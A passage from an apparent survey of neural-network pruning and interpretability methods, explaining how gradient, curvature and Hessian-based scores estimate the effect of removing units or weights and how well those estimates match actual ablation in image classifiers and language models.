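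In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study many versions of this question for multilayer perceptrons, such as finding a small set of units that preserves an output or one whose removal changes it. Many are NP-hard, and some belong to a class believed to be harder. Several remain hard even when the network has few layers or an approximate answer is enough.

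These worst-case results mean that no fast method can be guaranteed to work on every possible network, unless a central belief of computer science is wrong. They don't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases, and a fast method could still work well on most of them. But any claim that a search has found the smallest group should have separate evidence, such as a test of every subset in a small network.

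Adolfi and colleagues also show that some weaker questions are easy. One is how to find a set of units that preserves the output and contains at least one unit it can't lose. The units can be listed in any order and removed one after another from the start. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more unit makes it wrong. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in about 19 tests for the 458,752 MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B. The units left just before that removal form the set, but only the next unit on the list is known to be needed, and all the others might be unnecessary.

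### Cost and assumptions

In the table, n is the number of units, and a test is one measurement with some of them removed.

| Method | Cost | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values | Up to n tests per order, often thousands of orders | A unit's average effect in damaged networks reflects its role in the intact one |
| Greedy removal of k units | About k × n tests, or n for a single pass | Each unit in the best group looks like a good choice when its turn comes |
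| Learned mask | One training run for each λ and starting point | Half-open gates lead towards a good choice of fully open and closed ones |
| Grouping first | One pass to collect activations, with gradients if needed, then at least one test per group | Units that work together are active or influential together |
| Sparse interactions | About 2 to 8 × n log₂ n tests in *ProxySPEX* | Few interactions are large, and the large ones contain smaller ones |

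## How do pruning scores estimate the effect of removal?

Pruning scores estimate how much a removal would change the loss without carrying it out. They use the slope of the loss, and sometimes its curvature, measured while every unit is still in place. The backward run used in training computes these slopes, giving the derivative of the loss with respect to every activation and every weight at once. For each example, one forward and one backward run can therefore score all 458,752 MLP units of Llama-3.1-8B, whereas ablating them one at a time takes 458,752 forward runs.

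### One expansion behind the scores

Removing a unit means closing its gate, so that g goes from 1 to 0. A Taylor expansion predicts a function's value some distance away from its derivatives at one point. For this change it gives

ablation effect = −L′ + ½ L″ − ⅙ L‴ + …

where L′ is the slope of the loss at g = 1, L″ is its curvature there, and so on. If the loss changes along a straight line as the gate closes, the first term is exact. If it follows a parabola, the first two are.

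The same expansion works for weights and for several changes at once. If parameter i changes by d_i, then

change in loss = Σ_i s_i d_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij d_i d_j + higher-order terms

Here s_i is the slope for parameter i and H is the Hessian. Removal means d_i = −1 for a gate and d_i = −w_i for a weight. The diagonal entries H_ii are the curvatures along single parameters. The off-diagonal entries H_ij represent interactions between removals, because they measure how changing one parameter alters the slope for another. Most of the scores below keep only some of these terms.

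A Taylor expansion is reliable only for small changes, and complete deletion may not be a small change. Reed and Marks (1999) raise this objection in *Pruning Algorithms* and add that it is easy to plot error surfaces that look nothing like a parabola at large scales.

### Using the slope alone

Mozer and Smolensky kept only the first term, estimating a unit's relevance as −∂L/∂g with the gate fully open (g = 1). The network doesn't need an actual gate, because g always equals 1 and serves only to define the derivative. Since the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, they smoothed it by adding 20% of each new value to 80% of the running estimate.

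They compared the estimates with the measured harm from removal in their toy problem, which has four inputs and a correct output that depends only on input A.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimate from the slope | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The estimate identifies A as the one input that matters, but its value for A is about a twelfth of the measured harm. This is likely because the output unit's S-shaped response flattens near the target values, so closing the gate slightly changes the output very little, while closing it further changes the output a lot. The estimate also puts the other three inputs in the wrong order, with B below D, though all three values are close to zero.

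These estimates do not use the squared error that trained the network. The slope of a squared error is

∂L/∂g = 2 (output − target) × ∂output/∂g

and the first factor shrinks to zero as the network approaches the right answer. In the three-unit network, the output is exactly on target at 1.3, so unit 3 gets a score of 0 even though removing it raises the loss by 0.09. Suppose training had stopped slightly early, with an output of 1.29. The score would be 2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.006, still far below the true increase of 0.096.

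Mozer and Smolensky therefore measured relevance with the absolute error, |target − output|, whose slope does not fade in this way. With an output of 1.29, unit 3 scores 0.3, exactly the amount by which removing it raises the absolute error. But the score's accuracy depends on which side of the target the output lies. At 1.31 the score would be −0.3, because lowering the output slightly would bring it closer to 1.3, yet removing the unit would raise the error by 0.28. Their own networks couldn't overshoot their targets, which were −1 and 1, because all activations lay between those limits.

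They also compared absolute and squared error on a network whose output should be on when inputs A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and the other learned the exception. Averaged over 100 training runs, absolute error gave the rule unit a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. Squared error reversed the order, giving 0.029 for the rule unit and 0.033 for the exception unit. The network always learned the exception last, so that case had the largest remaining error and contributed most to the slope of the squared error.

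### Activation times gradient

If the unit's activation is a, the gated unit sends g × a to the next layer. The chain rule then gives ∂L/∂g = a × ∂L/∂a, and the estimated ablation effect becomes

−a × ∂L/∂a

The gradient ∂L/∂a is the change in loss per unit of activation. Zero ablation changes the activation by −a, so the estimated change in loss is −a × ∂L/∂a. Replacing the activation with another value r changes it by r − a, so the estimate becomes (r − a) × ∂L/∂a. If a unit outputs 5 on every input, replacing its activation with the mean changes nothing, and the estimate is correctly zero.

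Interpretability researchers call this formula attribution patching, a name Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* for using gradients as a linear approximation of activation patching. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the expansion to earlier papers, including one on pruning. Attribution patching takes two forward runs and one backward run to score every component on a pair of prompts. Directly patching each neuron at each position in a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs for the model Chinchilla 70B.

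*Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) scores a feature map by multiplying activation by gradient at each position, averaging over the positions and taking the absolute value. It does this separately for each example, then averages over the examples. Taking the absolute value before averaging over examples matters because, once training has converged, the slopes on different examples tend to cancel. If removing a unit would raise the loss by about 0.3 on one example and lower it by 0.3 on another, the signed average is 0, but the average absolute value is 0.3. When the signed values follow a bell curve around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so the score measures how much the slope varies across examples.

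Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used the same score for attention heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* and called the absolute value "crucial". However, taking the absolute value changes what the score estimates. The ablation effect is the average change in loss, which really is about zero for the unit in the example. The absolute version estimates how strongly the unit affects individual predictions, for better or worse. The absolute version also fails if the network fits every example perfectly under squared error, because each slope is then zero.

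The score is still used for language models. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) ranks all 250,880 MLP neurons in a model by summing −a × ∂L/∂a over the tokens of the model's answer. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) applies the score to the probability of the target answer. The alternative it considers, conductance, needs several runs per example, too many to score every neuron in a model with 4 to 20 billion weights.

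Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which the slope can badly underestimate an effect. The first is saturation. An attention head turns scores into attention weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is near either limit, the slope is close to zero, even if the replacement would change the score enough to move the weight well away from that limit. To fix this, they recalculate the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

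The second is cancellation between a component's direct effect and the response of later layers, which also occurs in self-repair. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the later response is −0.95, so the total is 0.05. If the linear approximation is off by only about 5% and puts the response at −1.00, the estimated total is zero. To disrupt this cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one later layer at a time, compute an estimate for each, and average the absolute values. This takes an extra backward run per layer, but no extra forward runs.

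### Adding the curvature

The slope gave unit 3 a score of 0, but the next term corrects this completely. With units 1 and 2 in place, the loss as a function of unit 3's gate is

(1 + 0.3g − 1.3)² = 0.09 (1 − g)²

At g = 1, the loss has slope 0 and curvature 0.18. Because the loss is a parabola in this gate, half the curvature, 0.09, is exactly the ablation effect.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), built a pruning method on this term. Le Cun had already independently developed a first-order procedure for single connections, according to Mozer and Smolensky. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives weight k the saliency

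saliency_k = ½ H_kk w_k²

This is what remains of the expansion for d_k = −w_k after three approximations. The "extremal" approximation assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, where every slope is zero, so it drops the first-order term. The "quadratic" approximation drops everything beyond the second order. The "diagonal" approximation drops the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian, which means that deleting several weights should raise the loss by the sum of the increases from deleting each one alone.

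The diagonal approximation saves the most computation. Le Cun and colleagues' digit classifier had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. The diagonal has only one entry per weight. They calculated it by passing second derivatives back through the layers, which takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. They train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the lowest-scoring weights and train again.

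At a true minimum, the diagonal entries of the Hessian can't be negative, so *Optimal Brain Damage* never predicts that a deletion will help. Yet removing some units does lower the loss. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, point out that training on small random batches may not settle at a minimum, and that a point with zero slope may be a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Reed and Marks make a similar point about networks whose training stopped early, but think it minor because one can put the slope term back.

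In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) apply the same correction to attribution patching. The correction is half the curvature along the direction of the replacement, and it leaves a smaller error. They compute the curvature by differentiating the slope in that direction, which avoids building the Hessian. They then divide the correction by the first-order estimate to get a reliability score. The first-order estimate is probably sound when the score is near 0, but when it is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. Unit 3 has a first-order estimate of 0, which Zhang and Wang treat as infinitely unreliable, so their method would rightly select it for correction.

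They argue that the curvature has to come from the whole network, not just from the unit's own activation function. Unit 3, for example, affects the output linearly, so all the curvature in its ablation effect comes from squaring the error at the end. One evaluation of the correction takes a forward run and two backward runs, whereas ablating a component directly takes a single forward run, so the correction saves computation only if one evaluation can serve many components.

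### From weights to units

*Optimal Brain Damage* scores single weights. One way to score a unit is to add up the scores of its weights, which is exact for first-order scores. For example, a ReLU unit with inputs of 1 and 2 and incoming weights of 3 and −1 has a weighted sum of 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, so its activation is 1. Its one outgoing weight is 2, and the slope of the loss with respect to the next unit's weighted sum is −0.5.

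| What to remove | Calculation | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| The unit, by its gate | −1 × (2 × −0.5) | 1 |
| First incoming weight | −3 × (1 × −1) | 3 |
| Second incoming weight | −(−1) × (2 × −1) | −2 |
| Outgoing weight | −2 × (1 × −0.5) | 1 |

The incoming weights' scores add up to 1, which is also the outgoing weight's score and the gate's score. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves this equality for any activation function whose output scales in proportion to its input, as a ReLU's does, provided the incoming total includes the bias's score. The equality holds because multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias by a positive number has the same effect as multiplying its activation, or all its outgoing weights, by that number.

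Many pruning methods square the scores as well as adding them, and the order matters. For incoming scores of 3 and −2, squaring the total gives 1² = 1, while adding the separate squares gives 3² + (−2)² = 13. Only the squared total estimates the squared effect of removing the unit. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues mostly add separate squares when they work from weights, because the total over a large group of weights tends towards zero at the end of training and is no longer very informative about the unit. Separate squares can't cancel, but they give a high score to a unit whose weights have large effects that offset one another, even if removing the whole unit would change little.

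The gate also gives a second-order score for the whole unit, ½ ∂²L/∂g². Theis, Korshunova and colleagues (2018), in *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning*, estimate it without calculating any second derivatives:

score = ½ × average over examples of (∂L/∂g)²

For losses based on the log of a predicted probability, the curvature is approximately the average squared slope if the network's predicted probabilities are close to the true ones. This average estimates the Fisher information. In the earlier case with slopes of 0.3 and −0.3 on two examples, the average slope is 0 but the score is 0.045. Theis and colleagues drop the first-order term because it should average to zero, and report that keeping it made pruning worse.

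Their score closely resembles the 2016 score of Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, with squares in place of absolute values. This resemblance offers a better justification for the 2016 score, which uses only first derivatives but whose success after training may come from approximating the curvature.

Scores are also hard to compare across layers. In a network of ReLU units without biases, Tanaka and colleagues show that the signed first-order scores of the weights add up to the same total in every layer. If that total is 12, a layer with 3 units has an average unit score of 4, while a layer with 12 units has an average of 1. This is reasonable for single removals, since a unit in a wide layer provides a smaller share of what passes through. But deleting all the low-scoring weights at once takes a disproportionate number from the largest layer, and can remove that layer entirely, disconnecting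 the network's input from its output. They address this by using scores that are always positive and recalculating them repeatedly during pruning, so that the scores of the remaining weights rise as a layer shrinks.

### Two weights on the same input

The diagonal approximation fails even in a simple case of redundancy. Suppose two weights, both equal to 1, multiply the same input, which is also 1. The target is 2 and the loss is (w1 + w2 − 2)², so the loss before any deletion is 0. Deleting one weight reduces the output to 1 and raises the loss to 1. Deleting both reduces the output to 0 and raises the loss to 4, but the diagonal approximation predicts a loss of 2 because it adds the effects of the two separate deletions.

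All four entries of the Hessian are 2. *Optimal Brain Damage* gives each weight a saliency of ½ × 2 × 1² = 1, which is the exact increase in loss when only that weight is deleted. When both weights are deleted together, it predicts an increase of 1 + 1 = 2, but the true increase is 4. The missing 2 comes from the two off-diagonal entries, each of which contributes ½ × 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 1.

First-order scores can't represent interactions between weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) scores weights one at a time but prunes a set of them together, and shows that the first-order prediction for the set is the sum of the individual scores.

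Dropping the off-diagonal terms means that the best k units to remove are the k with the lowest scores, so sorting a list replaces the search through combinations. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) considers units that feed directly into the output scores, with squared change in those scores as the measure. In that case, dropping the terms is exact only if the units' outgoing weight vectors are at right angles. If two active units each add 1 to a different output score, removing both produces a squared change of 1 + 1 = 2. If they both add 1 to the same score, the change is 2² = 4. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* also proposes a warning sign, the size of the Hessian's off-diagonal part divided by the size of the whole Hessian. This ratio is 0.71 for the two units that add to the same score, and 0 would mean no interaction.

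Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), kept the full Hessian and asked a different question. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to limit the damage. It looks for the changes d that minimise

½ Σ_i Σ_j H_ij d_i d_j, subject to d_q = −w_q

where q is the weight to delete. Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for minimising under a constraint, gives the change for every weight and the remaining cost:

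d_i = −w_q [H⁻¹]_iq / [H⁻¹]_qq

saliency_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq)

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal, then [H⁻¹]_qq = 1/H_qq, the other weights don't change, and the formula reduces to the one in *Optimal Brain Damage*.

If one of the two weights is removed, the other can grow to 2 and the loss stays at 0. The formula can't give this result directly, because a Hessian with all entries equal has no inverse. Hassibi and Stork handle such cases by adding a small constant α, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, to each diagonal entry. The saliency is then approximately α, and the adjustment moves the remaining weight from 1 to almost exactly 2.

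The score near 0 is correct for a deletion followed by this adjustment, but the ablation effect is 1. Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore estimates how easily the rest of the network could compensate for removing a weight, rather than how much the current network relies on it. This doesn't mean both weights can be removed. After the first deletion and adjustment, the remaining weight is 2 and its saliency is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, so recalculating the scores keeps it from being pruned too.

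Deleting the first weight without adjusting or retraining would move the network away from its loss minimum, and the extremal approximation would fail. The output would be 1, and deleting the second weight would raise the loss from 1 to 4. The curvature term would still account for an increase of only 1. The other 2 comes from the slope term, which *Optimal Brain Damage* drops.

Hassibi and Stork found strong off-diagonal terms in every problem they examined. In a nine-weight network that solves XOR, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each selected a different weight to remove, and only Optimal Brain Surgeon's choice left a network that could still solve XOR.

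They build the inverse Hessian in a single pass through the training data, updating it after each example. They approximate the Hessian by the average product of the output's slopes, which is accurate when the network's errors are small. Storage is the harder problem, because the inverse has one entry for every pair of weights. Reed and Marks calculate that a network with 671 weights needs about 450,000 entries. A language model with 7 billion weights would need 49 billion billion entries.

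### Magnitude pruning and shortcuts for large models

The simplest pruning rule deletes the weights closest to zero. Hassibi and Stork point out that this rule follows from the expansion if the Hessian has the same number c along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every saliency is then ½ c w², so sorting weights by saliency gives the same order as sorting them by size.

Curvature is seldom that uniform, since it depends on the inputs. Suppose a weight of 1 multiplies an input of 0.1, a weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 1, and the two products add up to the target output. The curvatures of the squared error are 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and 2 × 1² = 2, so the saliencies are 0.01 and 0.25. Magnitude pruning would delete the second weight because it is smaller, although removing it raises the error 25 times as much as removing the first.

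Methods for large language models correct for the size of the inputs but avoid the full Hessian. According to *S³* (2026), the widely used methods Wanda and SparseGPT adapt the principles of *Optimal Brain Damage* and Optimal Brain Surgeon respectively. Both work on one layer at a time and try to preserve that layer's output rather than the network's final loss. *OBS-Diff* (2025) gives the Hessian of the squared error in the layer's output as 2XXᵀ, where the columns of X hold the layer's inputs, so the Hessian depends only on those inputs. The rows of the weight matrix can each be pruned separately, and the matrix to invert is only as wide as the layer's input. SparseGPT also deletes weights in a fixed order, which reduces the computation needed to update the inverse after each deletion.

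Keeping only the diagonal of 2XXᵀ gives weight j a saliency of w_j² times the sum of its squared inputs. The square root of this is the size of the weight times the overall size of its input, which is the Wanda score. *Scalpel and Brush* uses a version for whole units:

score_i = (root mean square of a_i) × (length of unit i's outgoing weight vector)

Zeroing unit i removes a_i times its outgoing weights from the layer's output, so this score is exactly the root-mean-square change in that output. It does not account for the rest of the network, including the cancellation and saturation that led Mozer and Smolensky to distrust outgoing weights. In the three-unit example, where every activation is 1, it ranks the units in the same order as their outgoing weights.

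### Keeping the interactions

Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, return to the loss of the whole network and keep the interactions that *Optimal Brain Damage* drops. They give weight i the score

s_i d_i + Σ_j H_ij d_i d_j

The sum includes a term for every other weight that interacts with weight i. Calculating the term for every pair of weights separately would take as much computation as building the Hessian, but the score uses only the sum for each weight.

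To get that sum, Sun and colleagues first work out which layers can interact, either because an earlier layer's output feeds into a later one or because the network multiplies the two layers' outputs together, as in attention. They then run a modified forward pass that carries the combined effect of all the weight changes from layer to layer, instead of calculating each pair separately. A unit's score is the sum of the scores of the weights leading into and out of it. The calculation took about 6 times as long as an ordinary training step for a small convolutional network and about 16 times as long for an image transformer. They have not extended the method to recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step.

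Their definition omits the factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion. If one restores it and leaves out the slope, the score has a familiar meaning. It equals a weight's own second-order effect plus half of its interaction with each other weight, which is its Shapley value when the loss is exactly quadratic. For the two weights on the same input, this is 1 + 2/2 = 2 each, and the scores add up to the true joint cost of 4. (The two weights sit in the same layer, whereas Sun and colleagues derive the terms between different layers, so this illustrates the definition and not their algorithm.)

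The score also shares a weakness with Shapley values in that it counts interactions with every other weight, including those nobody plans to remove. Deleting just one of the two weights raises the loss by 1, as *Optimal Brain Damage* estimates, not 2. The score with interactions is right when both are deleted.

### When every derivative is zero

All of these derivative scores fail on units 1 and 2 of the three-unit network, whichever terms they keep. As with the learned mask, closing either gate slightly leaves the sum inside the "min" above 1, so the output doesn't change. The slopes, curvatures and off-diagonal entry between the two gates are therefore all zero, as are all the higher derivatives.

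| Units removed | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate, full Hessian | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 1.69 |

The estimates for single removals are right once they include the curvature. Derivatives at the starting point can't detect the joint loss of 1.00, because they describe only the flat stretch around that point and the loss begins only when the sum falls below 1. A more accurate Hessian would not help. For the two weights on the same input, by contrast, the full Hessian predicted the joint loss exactly.

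One remedy, used by Zhang and Wang, is to divide a large replacement into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. If gates 1 and 2 are closed together in five steps, their formula gives 0 for each of the first three steps, then 0.32 and 0.64. The total of 0.96 is close to the true effect of 1.00. The difference comes from the third step, which starts on the flat stretch and ends beyond it. But the pair must be chosen in advance, and the formula would still give 0 at every step if either gate were closed alone.

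Recalculating the scores after each deletion doesn't require such a choice, and it protects unit 2 as greedy removal does. After unit 1 is removed, the sum is exactly 1, at the edge of the flat stretch, so closing gate 2 raises the loss immediately. The curvature in that direction is 2, and half of it correctly predicts that removing unit 2 would raise the loss by 1.00, provided the program takes the derivative on the side where the gate closes.

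## How well do the estimates match real removal?

To test a pruning score, an experimenter removes the weights or units and compares the actual damage with the prediction. In image classifiers, the best scores rank units in nearly the same order as removal does, provided the experimenter measures the slope in the right place. In language models, estimates for important components can be off by half or more, and a few components with large effects are ranked far too low.

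### Early tests on single weights

Le Cun and colleagues deleted parameters from their digit classifier in order of saliency, lowest first, and compared the loss before retraining with the loss predicted from the sum of their saliencies. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions, roughly 30% of the network's 2,578 adjustable parameters. After that, the actual loss rose above the prediction.

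"Optimal Brain Damage" gives two reasons why its estimates become less accurate as more parameters are deleted. First, the diagonal approximation ignores interactions between deleted parameters, and doubling the number of deletions roughly quadruples the number of ignored pairs, from about 320,000 for 800 deletions to about 1.28 million for 1,600. Second, later deletions remove larger parameters, and the loss no longer follows a parabola over larger changes.

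The first 800 deletions are an easy test because they have the smallest predicted effects. The agreement shows that deleting these parameters together did about as little harm as predicted, but it doesn't show that the saliencies of the important parameters were accurate. Comparing different deletion orders is more informative. Deleting parameters by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them by size, and random deletion raised it so much that the curve didn't fit on the same graph.

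Hassibi and Stork repeated their XOR test with networks trained from other starting weights. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage sometimes selected a weight the network did not need, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. In the case Hassibi and Stork describe in detail, retraining could not repair the damage from removing the weights selected by the other two methods.

Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion, so this experiment tests whether the smaller network can solve XOR at all. It doesn't directly measure the ablation effect, which is how much the loss rises at the moment of deletion. A network with nine weights also has few it can lose, so deleting the wrong one probably does more harm there than in a large network.

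### Ranking the units of image classifiers

In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues compared several scores with the measured effect of removing units. They further trained VGG-16, a convolutional network with 4,224 feature maps, to recognise 200 species of birds. Then they removed the feature maps one at a time, recorded the absolute change in loss for each, and ranked the maps by it. They did the same with AlexNet and with other sets of photographs. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the measured ranking, calculated within each layer and averaged over the layers.

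| Score | VGG-16, birds | AlexNet, flowers | AlexNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Average activation | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| *Optimal Brain Damage* | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Activation times gradient | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

Activation times gradient was the best score or tied for best in all five combinations of network and dataset tested. The simpler scores were much less dependable. Average activation was a fairly good guide on flowers and almost useless on ImageNet, while the reverse was true of weight size. Mutual information between a map's activation and the correct class, tested only on VGG-16 with birds, reached 0.28.

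The correlations behind the 0.73 average also differ widely between layers. In the bird network, the correlation for activation times gradient was 0.95 in the first layer but only 0.54 in the eighth.

Comparing units from different layers is harder. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the bird network's maps together, the correlation for the activation-times-gradient score fell to 0.14, because the score's typical size varies with depth. Dividing each layer's scores by their overall size raised the correlation to 0.73. *Optimal Brain Damage* reached 0.65 without this correction. On ImageNet, its correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for the corrected gradient score.

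They ranked maps by the absolute change in loss because removing the maps that changed the loss least, in either direction, preserved accuracy better than starting with the maps whose removal lowered it. Those removals improved the loss individually, but the improvements didn't accumulate when the maps were removed together. So even a perfect estimate of each unit's signed ablation effect can be a poor guide to removing many units.

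### Where to measure the slope

In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues tested the squared slope at a unit's gate on larger networks trained on ImageNet. They zeroed each filter separately and compared its score with the resulting squared change in loss. The table gives the rank correlations over all the layers they tested.

| Network | Size of the weights | 2016 gradient score | Squared slope at the gate |
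|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.587 | 0.287 | 0.965 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 0.812 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.300 | 0.472 | 0.932 |

These correlations are very high for a score that takes little more computation than ordinary training. They partly reflect differences between layers, since a score that ranks the layers correctly will correlate well overall even if it ranks the units within them poorly. Within single layers, the gate score's average correlation was 0.870 in ResNet-101 and 0.849 in DenseNet-201.

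The accuracy of the gate score depends heavily on where the gate is. In an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, Molchanov and colleagues placed gates just before or just after a batch normalisation layer. For the convolutional layers directly affected, the score's correlation with real removal was 0.955 with gates after normalisation and 0.275 with gates before it.

A likely reason is that batch normalisation, during training, rescales each feature map by its spread over the current batch of images. If a gate in front of it weakens the map by 1%, the rescaling cancels the change, so the loss doesn't move and the slope is zero. Closing the gate completely does remove the map, but the slope doesn't reflect that. The cancellation holds for the batch as a whole but not for each image in it, which fits another of their results. With the gates before normalisation, using the slopes for individual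 images instead of the batch average raised the correlation over all layers from 0.295 to 0.900.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee good pruning. In the same network, *Optimal Brain Damage* had a correlation of 0.901 but pruned badly without retraining. The experimenters squared its scores to calculate the correlation, so a unit with a score of −5 counted as important. But they pruned using the signed scores, as the original method does, so the same unit was among the first removed. Such negative scores do occur in deep networks.

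Scores also go out of date as pruning proceeds. Molchanov and colleagues compared pruning with scores recalculated after each round of removals to pruning with scores calculated only once. The fixed scores did clearly worse, even when they were measured ablation effects rather than estimates.

Persand (2022), in *Improving Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks*, adds that a score that works well on average can still occasionally lead to a bad choice. Combining decisions based on several scores allowed more pruning than using any one of them alone.

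### Scores that stop at the layer's output

Wanda and SparseGPT consider only one layer's own output. For whole MLP units, Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, use a version of the Wanda score that they take from FLAP, a method for removing entire units:

s_k = (1/d) Σ_i |w_ki| × √(average of a_k²)

Here a_k is the activation of unit k, w_ki is its outgoing weight to entry i of the layer's output, and d is the number of entries. The average is over the tokens of some sample text. The score is high if the unit is often strongly active and has large outgoing weights.

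The formula only approximates the effect of removing a unit, even on the layer's own output. Suppose two units always have an activation of 1, and their outgoing weights are (2, 2) and (0, 3). The formula gives them scores of 2 and 1.5. But removing the first unit changes the output vector by √8, or about 2.83, in length, while removing the second changes it by 3, so the formula ranks them in the wrong order. The similar score in *Scalpel and Brush* avoids this error by using the length of the outgoing weight vector.

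The larger gap is between a unit's effect on the layer's output and its effect on the final prediction. Suppose the layer's output has two entries and later layers use only the first. Removing a unit that adds (0, 2) changes the layer's output four times as much as removing one that adds (0.5, 0), but only removing the unit that adds (0.5, 0) affects the prediction. Saturation and self-repair in later layers can widen the gap further.

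A layer-wise score also depends on what text the model processes, and it counts any activity on that text, useful or not. Jing and colleagues pruned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion weights that writes out long solutions before answering. They removed 4,338 of the 18,944 MLP units in every layer. One version removed the units with the lowest scores. The other kept up to a fifth of those units and instead removed units that were more active in long correct solutions than in short correct solutions to the same problem.

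The score was less likely to select these replacement units than to select an average unit. Yet on two sets of maths problems, accuracy with the replacements changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points, and the model's solutions became shorter. The score apparently overstated how important hundreds of units per layer were for reaching the right answer. This experiment compares two large sets of units, so it can't show how far the score was off for any single unit. Jing and colleagues also protected the 30% of units with the highest scores, so the result doesn't cast doubt on the top of the ranking.

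### Choosing neurons in Llama-3.1-8B

Shilov and colleagues checked their score, activation times gradient, in two ways. In one, they used it to search for known arithmetic units. Its top 40 units included 17 of the 28 for addition, whereas 40 units chosen at random from the layer's 14,336 would include 0.08 of the 28 on average. The score also found 20 of the 26 units for questions about hours and 13 of the 16 for months.

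The estimates agree strongly with the list of arithmetic units, but that list was not made by removing units. The researchers who compiled it trained a method to find the directions in the model's activations that carry the result, then picked units whose outgoing weights point in those directions. A unit on the list could therefore have a small ablation effect, and some of the 23 high-scoring units missing from it could have large ones.

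In the other check, which did use ablation, Shilov and colleagues applied eight scores to one million prompts. For each score, they selected the five highest-ranked units per layer on every prompt, then formed groups from them using the same procedure. The table shows how many prompts had at least one group that passed the three ablation tests for necessity, sufficiency and layer necessity.

| Score | Prompts covered |
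|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next word | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the lead over the runner-up | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of outgoing weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Baseline: units shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

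The choice of gradient makes little difference, but leaving it out reduces coverage by almost three quarters. The sixth row selects units by activation times the length of the outgoing weights, which is exactly how much zeroing a unit changes its layer's output on that token. This worked no better than selecting by activation alone, so knowing how much a unit adds to the layer's output was of little use without knowing how the rest of the model responds.

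Scores without a gradient may still be better than chance. Shilov and colleagues built the shuffled baseline from groups that the best score had found and that had passed the tests, so it already contained influential units. Coverage also depends on whether the selected units form recurring groups, which is separate from how accurately a score estimates each unit's effect.

### Estimates and exact effects compared

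Zhang and Wang directly compared first-order estimates with true effects, mostly for attention heads. They measured the true effects by replacing activations with ones from another prompt and recording the change in the model's output. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of all the true effects. This error ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on a name-retrieval task and 53% on recalling facts.

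Such an error can badly misplace a head in a ranking. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated words had the seventh-largest true effect on name retrieval, but its estimated effect was too small by a factor of 4.4. This put it in 27th place, outside the top 20 that Zhang and Wang were trying to recover. Ranking heads by their estimated effects still recovered 95% of those 20, so the estimates were good for drawing up a shortlist but unreliable for deciding whether a particular head belonged on it.

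Adding the curvature reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations. In the other combination, the replacement was so large that the correction overshot, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. Splitting the replacement into five steps reduced that error to 18%. On name retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error from 20% to 3.5%.

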